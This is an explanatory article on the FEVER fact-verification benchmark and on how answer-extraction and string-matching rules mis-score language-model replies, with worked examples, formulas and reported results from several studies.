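# Fact-verification benchmarks such as FEVER and the errors of scoring language-model answers by string matching

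## How a written answer becomes a score

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether the available evidence supports or contradicts a statement. Researchers test software on this task using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. Each item in a fact-verification benchmark starts with a claim, a single declarative sentence. The system either receives evidence with the claim or searches for it, usually in a reference work such as Wikipedia, and then gives a verdict. Human annotators have already judged the claim, and their judgement is the reference label. In the simplest case, the score is the share of claims where the verdict matches the reference label.

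The best-known benchmark of this kind is FEVER, which has three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the task with the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The claim is false, since Kauai belongs to Hawaii and Fiji's largest island is Viti Levu. A system can refute it by finding a sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island, even though that sentence never mentions Fiji. Verification differs from question answering partly because a claim may leave out the information that would refute it, whereas a question usually contains the information needed to find its answer.

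The baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built ended in a classifier, a model whose only possible outputs are the three labels. Scoring a classifier only requires comparing its label with the reference label. A language model produces text instead. In response to "Is this claim true? Answer yes or no", it may write "No.", a paragraph on the geography of Fiji, or an apology. Before the reply can be scored, a rule has to find the answer in it. This step is called answer extraction, and the whole rule that turns a model's output into a yes or a no is called the readout.

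### The common rules

Many evaluators use existing software to score answers. Two widely used packages are lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source framework for running benchmarks on language models, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* describes a pipeline in which the raw response passes through a series of filters, and only the filtered text reaches the scorer. The rules below are those that evaluators most often put into such pipelines. They assume a yes/no prompt, so the expected answer to a false claim is "no". In each rule, `reply` is the text the model wrote.

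Normalisation usually comes first. It removes differences that carry no meaning, such as capital letters, punctuation and stray spaces.

`text = trim(delete_punctuation(lowercase(reply)))`

Some scoring software ignores case and punctuation only if the user asks it to. The `exact_match` metric in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* uses a function from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Exact Match metric*, case and punctuation both count by default, so "No." does not match "no". If the user turns on all the options, the function first deletes any patterns the user has listed, then lowercases the text, then removes punctuation and finally digits. This order can affect the result. In one of the function's worked examples, the user lists "yell" for deletion, which turns the prediction "yelling" into "ing". The reference "YELLING" stays intact because it has not yet been lowercased, so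 the two do not match.

Exact match accepts a reply only if the entire text equals the expected string.

`correct = (text == "no")`

If the reference answer is "No", exact match accepts "No." after normalisation but rejects "No, it is Viti Levu". Prefix match accepts both because it checks only the start of the reply.

`verdict = first_word(text) if it is "yes" or "no", else none`

Inspect's `match()` scorer looks for the target answer at a set position in the reply, and UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* gives the end as the default. With this default, the reply "No, it is Viti Levu" scores zero when the target is "No", because it ends in "Levu". The default makes sense for prompts that ask the model to reason first and answer last.

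A looser rule scans the reply for the first whole word that is either "yes" or "no", wherever it stands.

`verdict = first word in text that is "yes" or "no", else none`

Substring search drops even the requirement of a whole word.

`correct = ("no" in lowercase(reply))`

Inspect's `includes()` scorer, as shown in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, converts the reply and the target to lower case and looks for the target anywhere in the reply, without checking for word boundaries. This is a reasonable test for a long and distinctive target such as "Viti Levu", but a target of "no" also matches "not", "know", "cannot", "another" and "north".

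Evaluators can also ask the model to put its answer after a fixed marker, then extract the text that follows with a regular expression (a search pattern for text).

`verdict = first word after "final answer:" in lowercase(reply), else none`

This rule has to run before normalisation, which would delete the colon. The equivalent scorer in Inspect is `answer("word")`, which takes the next word after "ANSWER:" and, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, is often used for yes/no answers. The rule works only if the model follows the requested format. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen models questions of the form "Is it true that p?" and told them to finish with "So, the answer is" and a letter. They began with exact match. After finding that some models strayed from the format, they also accepted replies that opened with phrases such as "Yes", "No",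 "That is correct" or "That is not accurate".

The last common rule uses the model's probabilities instead of a written answer. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. The evaluator can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply.

`verdict = "yes" if logprob("yes") > logprob("no") else "no"`

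The harness' `acc` metric for multiple-choice tasks follows the same logic and picks the answer option with the highest log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the option's text. A variant, `acc_norm`, divides the log-likelihood by the number of characters in the option, which can change the result for a pair as short as "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.4. The log-likelihoods are −1.20 and −0.92, so `acc` selects "no". Divided by three characters and two, they become −0.40 and −0.46, so `acc_norm` selects "yes". According to lm-evaluation-harness' *lm_eval.scorers*, the harness' `FirstTokenScorer` by default strips white space from the written reply and then applies exact match. It uses no probabilities by default, although its name suggests that it does.

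Comparing token scores always yields an answer, but it may differ from the one the model would have written. A chat model may begin with "Sure" or decline the question, and the probabilities of the answer options as the first token then have little to do with its eventual answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token choices with written answers to multiple-choice questions for six models. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two differed on up to 66.2% of opinion-survey questions. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, they differed on 51.4% of questions, and the model's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by first tokens. The gaps were much smaller for the larger and better-behaved models, with a difference in accuracy of under one percentage point for the Mistral family.

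Newer models have the same problem. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.20% and 77.20%. The fourth read the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position after a chat template, the formatting that wraps a user's message, and gave 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model often would not have written its answer letter at that position. The gap between the chat-template method and reading the written answers was smaller on other models, at 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 on a Mistral model, so no fixed correction would fix the scores.

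### Seven replies to one claim

To show how the rules differ, the table below applies four of them to seven possible replies to the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", for which the expected answer is "no". Exact match and prefix match work on normalised text. Exact match and substring search test only for "no", so they return "correct" or "wrong" and do not distinguish a "yes" from a missing answer. The other two rules can also return no verdict, which most software counts as wrong.

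| Reply | A human reader's verdict | Exact match | Prefix match | First "yes" or "no" | Substring "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | refuted | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| "That is incorrect, it is Viti Levu" | refuted | wrong | no verdict | no verdict | wrong |
| "Yes, that claim is false" | refuted | wrong | wrong (reads "yes") | wrong (reads "yes") | wrong |
| "There is no doubt this is wrong" | refuted | wrong | no verdict | correct | correct |
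| "Probably not" | refuted, with some doubt | wrong | no verdict | no verdict | correct |
| "I can't verify this" | none | wrong | no verdict | no verdict | wrong |
| (empty) | none | wrong | no verdict | no verdict | wrong |

A human reader would find five replies that reject the claim. Exact match and prefix match each credit one of them, the first-occurrence rule credits two, and substring search credits three. Substring search comes closest to the human count, but largely by luck. It accepts "Probably not" because "not" begins with the letters "no", and "There is no doubt this is wrong" because of the "no" in "no doubt". Both substring search and the first-occurrence rule would also credit "There is no doubt this is right". Using a contraction can change the result too, since substring search rejects "I can't verify this" but accepts "I cannot verify this".

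Several of these replies are of types that cause problems throughout language-model evaluation. "That is incorrect, it is Viti Levu" is a paraphrase, because it gives the expected verdict in different words. "There is no doubt this is wrong" is also a paraphrase, but it happens to contain the right string.

A hedged answer, such as "Probably not", leans towards a verdict but qualifies it or expresses doubt. The benchmark's designers should decide whether such an answer deserves full credit. Under string matching, the credit depends instead on the wording, so "Probably not" and "Probably false" receive different scores.

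An abstention, such as "I can't verify this", is a reply that gives no verdict and states that the model lacks the information or ability to give one. A refusal also gives no verdict, but for reasons of policy, safety or the model's stated role. An example is "I'm not able to discuss factual claims in this role", which substring search would score as a correct "no" because "not" contains "no". The wording doesn't always show whether a reply is an abstention or a refusal, since "I can't" may indicate either a lack of knowledge or a prohibition.

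An unparsed answer is a reply in which the extraction rule finds no answer. The same reply can be unparsed under one rule but not another. For example, prefix match finds no answer in "There is no doubt this is wrong", but the first-occurrence rule finds one. An empty reply is unparsed under every rule that reads text.

### Extraction and comparison

A scorer can fail when it extracts the answer from a reply or when it compares that answer with the reference label. Extraction may find nothing or pick up the wrong text. In "Yes, that claim is false", for example, the verdict is "false", but the rule extracts "yes". Comparison may reject a correctly extracted answer. If a reply ends with "Final answer: false", the marker rule extracts "false", but a comparison with "no" or "refuted" fails unless the software treats the three words as equivalent. Exact match and substring search combine extraction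 and comparison, which makes it harder to tell which one failed.

Verma tested how answer extraction affects scores by applying three rules to the same set of model replies. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, once. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after a fixed marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%, because some replies did not have their final value there. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it often took a number from the middle of the working. Loosening a rule therefore does not necessarily make it fairer. A yes/no readout has different weaknesses, but it can fail in the same way, because "no" can appear in the middle of an explanation.

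Comparing an answer with the reference can also introduce errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines an extraction function for a multilingual mathematics benchmark. The function treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so the German "1.000", which means one thousand, becomes 1. In fact verification, the scorer must decide which verdicts count as equal to the reference label. When Suzgun and colleagues asked a plain "Is it true that p?" about false statements, they accepted both "No" and "Undeterminable". Under that policy, a model that abstains on the Kauai claim is marked correct. It would get a zero on a strict yes/no test and on FEVER, where "not enough information" is a separate label and the claim's reference label is "refuted".

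A scorer can mark a correct answer wrong, as every rule in the table does with "Yes, that claim is false". It can also mark a wrong answer correct. Substring search does this with "Yes, Kauai is Fiji's largest island, north of New Zealand", because "north" contains "no". The same reply can produce either error, depending on the claim. If the claim were "Fiji's largest island is Viti Levu", which is true, then "Yes, that claim is false" would be wrong, but prefix match would credit it. Wrong answers marked correct are harder to catch, because evaluators who check their scorer tend to start with the answers it rejected.

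The error rate of simple matching rules depends heavily on the kind of reply. When Wang and colleagues assigned models' written replies to the options of survey questions, string matching classified 55% of them correctly, while a small language model trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled replies reached 99%. Those replies were often discursive answers to questions of opinion. Pattern matching can do far better on more orderly output. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a hand check of 200 replies, in which pattern matching had extracted the correct answer from 98.5% of them.

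### When the rule finds nothing

An evaluation must still score answers that couldn't be parsed, and methods vary. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* counts them as incorrect. *ABCD* (2026) tries four patterns in turn, takes the last match, and picks an answer at random if all four fail. A random pick is right one time in ten on a question with ten options, but it would be right half the time in a yes/no test, where the empty reply in the table would have an even chance of full credit.

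Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect records separate codes for a reply in the wrong format, a refusal and an empty reply. It also distinguishes "incorrect", for an answer that is wrong or unusable, from "no answer", for a reply with nothing to grade. By default, both count as zero and stay in the denominator, so the reported accuracy is the same either way. But if a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's answers, returns a grade that the software cannot read, Inspect excludes the item from the average.

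The test's settings can also cause an unparsed answer. Evaluators cap the length of replies, and a model that explains first can reach the cap before it answers. Verma measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K as 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. A short cap seems natural for questions with one-word answers, and it is harmless as long as the model puts that word first.

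## FEVER: how its claims were written, labelled and scored

Thorne and colleagues published FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) in 2018, when most datasets that paired claims with evidence were small. The 2017 Fake News Challenge, for example, attracted 50 teams, but its dataset was built on only 300 claims. FEVER has 185,445 claims, enough to train a neural network. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) still count it among the most widely studied benchmarks in the field.

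### Writing the claims

Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages in the June 2017 version of English Wikipedia. These were 5,000 pages from a most-visited list and the pages those linked to. Each annotator received a random sentence and wrote single-fact claims about the subject of its page.

Claims that only restated the source sentence would have been too easy to verify, but claims that drew freely on general knowledge might not have been verifiable from Wikipedia. As a compromise, the annotators also received a "dictionary" containing the first sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. For example, one source sentence listed India's neighbours, and the dictionary entry for China described it as the world's most populous country. An annotator could combine the two into a claim that India borders the world's most populous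 country, which takes two pages to check.

The annotators then altered their claims in six ways, called mutations. The annotation guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK".

| Mutation | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France |
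| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU |

The type of mutation does not determine the label. Obama did visit France, for instance, so changing the country left the claim true. This is one reason the claims needed a separate round of labelling.

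Negation caused the most trouble. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the authors redesigned the interface to highlight any mutation that contained the word. The guidelines also told annotators to avoid speculative, cautious or vague wording, such as "might be" or "it is reported that". FEVER's claims are therefore unhedged, and the benchmark does not test how a system handles hedged ones. It also has no label such as "probably false" for a language model that hedges its answer.

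One sentence could lead to several claims, so many FEVER claims are variants of one another. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) sorts a sample of 100 claims into 43 families and resamples whole families when estimating uncertainty. A system that gets one variant wrong is likely to get others wrong too, so a margin of error that treats claims as independent will be too narrow.

### Labelling the claims

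The annotation team had 50 members, 25 of whom only wrote claims. The annotators who labelled a claim knew which Wikipedia page it came from, but not which sentence. They saw the introductory section of that page and of the pages it linked to, and could add other Wikipedia pages. They were advised to spend no more than two to three minutes on each claim.

To label a claim as supported or refuted, an annotator had to select sentences that on their own gave a strong reason to believe the claim was true or false. An annotator who found no such sentences could choose "not enough information" (NEI). Annotators also flagged 6.63% of the claims, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", as too vague or ambiguous, and these were excluded.

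The authors then divided the claims into four sets, keeping all claims from the same source page together.

| Set | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Reserved for a competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

The training set is unbalanced, so a system that always answers "supported" would be right on 55% of its claims, but on only a third of those in each of the other sets. The competition later used a development set of 19,998 claims, the size of the original development and test sets combined, so development-set results from different papers may refer to different sets of claims.

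To check the consistency of the labels, five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance.

`kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)`

Here, P is the average share of annotator pairs who agree on a claim. C is the share who would agree if annotators picked labels at random, using each label as often as the real annotators did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. FEVER's kappa was 0.6841. If the three labels were equally common, C would be one third and P about 0.79, so two annotators would disagree on roughly one claim in five. With the training set's label frequencies, P would be about 0.81. Thorne and colleagues considered the kappa encouraging for a task in which annotators had to find their own evidence, and compared it with 0.70 on an earlier dataset whose annotators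 received the evidence with each statement.

FEVER also reports a check of 227 examples by its authors, who found 91.2% correct. Four had the wrong label. In most of the other faulty examples, the label was right but the selected sentences did not fully justify it. A wrong-label rate of under 2% seems low given how often annotators disagreed. This is probably because the authors were reviewing finished annotations, and it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to arrive at the same one independently.

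### What the labels mean

Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth considering. A FEVER verdict describes how a claim relates to Wikipedia as it stood in June 2017. Wikipedia can be wrong or contradict itself. Thorne and colleagues found one page that ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd.

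The NEI label covers some claims that many readers would consider refuted. Wikipedia describes Shakira as "a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer", but annotators were advised to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NEI, because a person can hold two citizenships. Labelling it "refuted" would require more explicit evidence, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship.

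The annotators agreed on similar rules for other common cases. A page that calls someone an actor does not refute the claim that they were a lawyer, since people can have several jobs. The annotators treated a claim that an actor appeared in a film as refuted only if the person was born after the film's release or made their acting debut years after it. A person who won five Academy Awards also won three, so a claim that they won three counts as supported.

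These rules matter when FEVER claims are put to a language model. If asked whether Shakira is Canadian, a model may well reply "No, she is Colombian". A yes/no readout would correctly record this as a rejection of the claim, but the answer would still be scored as wrong against FEVER's label, because the model was asked a different question from the one the annotators answered.

The NEI label is meant for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute. But annotators searched introductory sections for a few minutes, so the label often means only that they found no evidence.

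### Label accuracy and the FEVER score

FEVER has two main measures. Label accuracy is the share of claims given the correct verdict. The FEVER score also requires the right evidence, unless the reference label is "not enough info" (NEI).

`label accuracy = (number of claims where v = r) / N`

`FEVER score = (number of claims where v = r, and either r = NEI or some set G in E lies wholly within S) / N`

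For each claim, v is the system's verdict and r is the reference label. E is the collection of evidence sets that annotators recorded, each sufficient to justify the label. S contains the first five sentences the system returns as evidence. The FEVER score cannot exceed label accuracy, because it requires a correct label and adds a further condition.

One example in the FEVER paper is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Its reference label is "supported", and its evidence is two sentences from different pages. Sentence A places the riots in Los Angeles County, and sentence B describes Los Angeles County as the most populous in the country. Assuming that A and B together form the only recorded evidence set, the measures would treat five possible outputs as follows.

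| Verdict | Evidence returned, in order | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | A, B and an irrelevant sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Supported | A only | 1 | 0 |
| Supported | A, four irrelevant sentences, then B | 1 | 0 |
| Supported | A and an unrecorded sentence with the same content as B | 1 | 0 |
| NEI | A and B | 0 | 0 |

The third output fails because B comes sixth. According to sheffieldnlp's *FEVER Scorer*, the documentation for the official scoring software, the program discards any sentences after the fifth without a penalty. A system can therefore always return five sentences without lowering its FEVER score, although its evidence precision, a secondary measure, will fall. The fourth output fails because the software identifies a sentence by its page title and line number, not its text. AVeriTeC, a later benchmark, compares the content of the evidence instead.

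Annotators needed to combine several sentences for only 16.82% of claims. Schmaltz and Beam (2020) report in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* that around 88% of training claims have a single-sentence evidence set.

The code in *scorer.py* also compares labels by exact match, and its only normalisation is to convert the verdict and the reference label to capital letters. The data files use the strings "SUPPORTS", "REFUTES" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO", so "refutes" passes, but "Refuted", "REFUTES." and "No" all fail. Anyone testing a language model therefore has to extract the label from the model's answer separately.

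### The first systems

The baseline system worked in three stages. It retrieved the five pages most similar to the claim, picked five sentences from them, and passed these to a classifier that chose a label. On the test set, its label accuracy was 50.91% and its FEVER score was 31.87%. Finding the evidence was harder than choosing the label. When given the correct sentences, the same classifier reached 80.82% accuracy on the development set. In 58.27% of 961 sampled errors, the system had found no correct evidence.

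The competition followed in the summer of 2018. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that 23 teams took part and 19 beat the baseline, which scored slightly lower on the competition's hidden test set than on the original one. The table below shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Rank and system | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
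|---|---|---|---|
| 1. UNC-NLP | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| 2. UCL Machine Reading Group | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| 16. Withdrawn entry | 0.01 | 33.45 | 30.20 |
| 18. Withdrawn entry | 86.07 | 33.33 | 28.67 |
| 20. Baseline | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 |

The lower half of the table shows a weakness in the FEVER score. A third of the test claims are NEI and need no evidence, so a program that answers NEI every time scores 33.33%. It would have taken 16th place, ahead of the baseline. The system that came 16th found almost no evidence, yet it outranked the one with the highest evidence recall. FEVER scores in the low thirties are therefore a poor measure of a system's ability to verify claims.

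The winning system also used page-view statistics to rank candidate pages. Thorne and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version of their report that this exploited FEVER's sampling of claims from popular pages. The 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest, since by 2020 Schmaltz and Beam had used a single model of modest size to exceed the accuracy of every entry.

In 2019, a second competition, FEVER 2.0, invited teams to write claims that would make other teams' systems fail. According to Liu and colleagues, two of the attacks left the systems' labels correct but reduced their FEVER scores to zero, because the systems could no longer find the evidence.

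### Verdicts from the claim alone

A system could do well on label accuracy without using evidence if the wording of a claim gave away its label. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training BERT, a language model often used as a classifier, on FEVER claims without evidence. It labelled 61.7% of development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. The best system from the 2018 competition, which did use evidence, was only about eight percentage points better.

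The authors looked for the cause by ranking phrases according to their local mutual information (LMI) with each label.

`LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )`

In this formula, w is a phrase and l is a label. The first factor is larger for common phrases, and the second is larger for phrases that occur with one label more often than expected. The phrases most closely associated with "refuted" were mostly negations. In the training set, 83% of uses of "did not" and 88% of uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of all training claims are refuted. The pattern was even stronger in the development set. Schuster and colleagues attribute it to how annotators altered true claims to produce false ones.

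BERT might also have learned some of the facts from its earlier training on Wikipedia. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained a simpler model twice, once with word representations that carry some knowledge of the world and once with random ones. The first version reached 57.3% accuracy and the second 54.1%, so the knowledge in the word representations contributed little.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the label can't be predicted from the claim alone. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label but the opposite facts. Matching each claim with the other claim's evidence produces two more pairs, as in this example.

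| Claim | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team" |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | refuted | supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | supported | refuted |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a system that ignores the evidence can only be right half the time. The 956 new pairs use only supported and refuted claims. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases. BERT's accuracy with evidence fell from 86.2% on the original two-label development claims to 58.3% on the new pairs. The accuracy of the 2018 competition winner fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

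The drop shows that these models relied heavily on something other than the evidence, but the wording of the claims may not be the only cause. Much of the new evidence is false, so a model that has learned the facts of Magic Johnson's career is also at a disadvantage. Schuster and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a system to check the claim only against the text provided.

Attempts to remove the bias through training have had limited success. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims whose label differed from the one suggested by a give-away phrase, which raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs to 61.6%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained the main model together with one that saw only the claims, so that the main model gained less from learning to predict labels from the claims alone. This raised accuracy by 9.8 points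 over ordinary training. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the resulting accuracy as 66.25%, the highest of the methods it compares.

Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, concluded that FEVER is "somewhat free of superficial artefacts", while acknowledging that this was at odds with the earlier findings. They found that 86% of claims with "not" and 90% of those with "only" had the same label, but that each word occurred in just 4% of claims. Using another measure, they identified the same phrases as Schuster and colleagues had.

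Adding up the contributions of single words helps reconcile the two results. If "not" and "only" never occurred together, using both as cues would improve on random guessing by about four percentage points (0.04 × 0.53 + 0.04 × 0.57). BERT, given only the claims, beat random guessing by 28 points. No single word is a serious problem, but a trained model can combine many weak cues that a word-by-word analysis would dismiss.

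Evidence still raises scores on FEVER. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model related to BERT scored 61.50% from claims alone and 88.93% with evidence. On two other datasets in the same comparison, the claim-only version did better than the version that also received a second text. Removing the NEI claims from FEVER raised the claim-only score to 79.09% and the score with evidence to 92.24%, so the benefit of evidence shrank from 27 points to 13. A high score on supported and refuted claims is therefore a weaker sign of verification than the same score on all three labels.

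NEI claims have their own shortcut. They have no annotated evidence, so anyone training a classifier on pairs of claims and evidence has to supply some text for them. Thorne and colleagues tried random Wikipedia sentences and sentences from the page most similar to the claim. When claims with the other labels were paired with the correct evidence, the classifier trained on random sentences seemed better, at 88.00% against 80.82%. In the full system, its FEVER score on the development set was only 23.53%, against 32.57% for the other version. This classifier tended to misclassify related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation.

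*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reports a more extreme case on a subset of FEVER. A simple model based on word frequencies was trained with a placeholder in place of evidence for NEI claims. It scored 1.000 when tested with the same placeholder and 0.000 when tested with relevant-looking sentences from a keyword search. Results on NEI claims are hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what text the system received.

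FEVER is still useful, but these problems limit what it can show by itself. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) advises people who build fact-checking applications not to test them on FEVER alone.

### Missing evidence

The FEVER score relies on annotators having recorded all the evidence a system might reasonably find, but they did not. Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the data to expert annotators, who were told to search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit. The experts selected 95.42% of the sentences that the regular annotators had chosen, but the regular annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' evidence.

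The gap is less serious than it looks, because a system needs only one complete evidence set. Most of the low figures came from claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mainly from lists of films. Still, a system that returns one of the unrecorded sentences gets no credit for it. Thorne and colleagues examined a sample of the baseline's errors and found that the system had retrieved valid new evidence in 21.85% of them.

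Missing evidence can also make the label wrong. After the 2018 competition, volunteers and organisers reviewed evidence that the competing systems had returned for 618 claims. Thorne and colleagues report that 87 claims labelled NEI should have been labelled supported or refuted, in almost equal numbers. The reviewers also found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled supported or refuted. The sample favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, so the share of faulty labels in FEVER as a whole is probably much lower than 87 in 618. However, mislabelled claims may account for a substantial part of a very accurate system's errors.

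A more recent study suggests a larger problem, but its evidence is weaker. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first looks up a claim in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and searches the web if that is not enough. On 1,000 supported and refuted FEVER claims, its best version reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, of 0.93. Two graduate students reviewed 150 NEI claims for which the system had consistently found evidence, and at least one of them judged that evidence sufficient in over 70% of cases.

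Counting a case when only one annotator agrees is a generous standard. The students gave the same answer in 70.7% of cases, but more than half of that agreement could occur by chance because there were only two possible answers, and their kappa was only 0.385. These figures imply that both students accepted the evidence in about 46% of cases. The sample also left out NEI claims for which the system found nothing, so the result cannot be generalized to all NEI claims.

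FEVER's labels are based on Wikipedia in 2017, whereas the system could use anything on the web years later. In one reported example, the system refuted a claim that Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president by citing a news article that called Donald Trump the president-elect. Such evidence may settle a claim, but it does not show that the original annotators mislabelled it. The 2018 review provides better evidence of mislabelling because its reviewers applied FEVER's own guidelines to sentences from Wikipedia.

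Kolli and colleagues conclude that leaving NEI claims out of their main comparison was justified. However, their prompt for the web-search stage allowed the model to answer only "supported" or "refuted", and they acknowledge that the system has no proper way of handling NEI claims. Its accuracy was 93.1% on supported and refuted claims but 70.2% with all three labels included. The high F1 score also owes much to what the underlying model had learned in training. GPT-4o mini reached 0.80 from the claims alone and 0.92 when it handled both stages.

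## FEVER put to prompted language models

The systems in the 2018 competition learned the task from FEVER's training claims. A prompted language model usually gets only an instruction and a few worked examples, which have to convey both the task and the verdict format the scoring software accepts.

### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on FEVER. The model received each claim without evidence. Under the ReAct method, short for "reasoning and acting", it alternated between writing a thought and taking one of three actions. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of the entity's Wikipedia page, or five similar page titles if the page did not exist. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string. `finish[answer]` ended the run and submitted the text in brackets as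 the answer.

The prompt contained three claims from FEVER's training set, each with a handwritten series of thoughts and actions leading to the label. In the paper's tests, more examples did not help. Each run had a limit of five steps and returned no answer if it had not reached `finish` by then.

The ReAct paper compares ReAct with simpler prompts built from the same examples. Standard prompting asks for the answer straight away, while chain of thought asks the model to reason in writing first. Self-consistency samples 21 chains of thought and takes the most common answer. The paper also tests two combinations, one that switches from ReAct to self-consistency if ReAct returns no answer, and one that switches from self-consistency to ReAct if the most common answer has less than half the votes. The table gives the results in per cent for FEVER and for HotpotQA, whose questions each require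 facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.

| Method | FEVER, accuracy | HotpotQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 57.1 | 28.7 |
| Chain of thought | 56.3 | 29.4 |
| Self-consistency | 60.4 | 33.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| ReAct | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 62.0 | 35.1 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 64.6 | 34.2 |
| Best supervised result listed | 89.5 | 67.5 |

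The FEVER column shows label accuracy, so a correct label counts even if the model found no evidence for it. Yao and colleagues attribute ReAct's lead over chain of thought on FEVER to its access to accurate, up-to-date information, since supported and refuted claims may differ only slightly. Up-to-date information can also lower a model's score, because FEVER's labels are based on Wikipedia as it stood in June 2017.

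### The supervised score of 89.5

The last row of the table suggests that PaLM-540B was about 25 points behind systems trained on FEVER. The supervised FEVER figure that Yao and colleagues cite comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues combined a Wikipedia search component with BART, a model that generates text. They assigned each FEVER label a single output token and trained the system to produce it, so the verdict did not have to be extracted from a sentence. They tested two versions of the task, one with all three labels and one with only supported and refuted claims.

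| System | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 64.0 | 81.1 |
| BART with retrieval | 72.5 | 89.5 |
| Best previous system | 76.8 | 92.2 |

The 89.5 in *ReAct*'s table is therefore a two-label result. It isn't comparable to PaLM-540B's scores if those cover all three labels, as *ReAct*'s description of FEVER implies. Random guessing is right half the time with two equally common labels and a third of the time with three. The two-label version also doesn't require a model to distinguish claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims it doesn't settle.

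A simple adjustment for guessing shows that the different chance levels explain only part of the gap.

`adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)`

The retrieval system's adjusted accuracy is 0.79 with two labels and 0.59 with three. The third label makes the task harder as well as reducing the chance of a correct guess.

A fairer comparison is with *Atlas* (2022), which describes another model that retrieves text before answering. Trained on all of FEVER's training claims, Atlas scored 78% on the three-label test set, and 80.1%, a record at the time, when it searched the copy of Wikipedia released with FEVER. The best PaLM-540B result is about 15 points below that record, rather than 25. With at most 65 training examples, Atlas scored 64.3%, almost the same as PaLM-540B's 64.6%.

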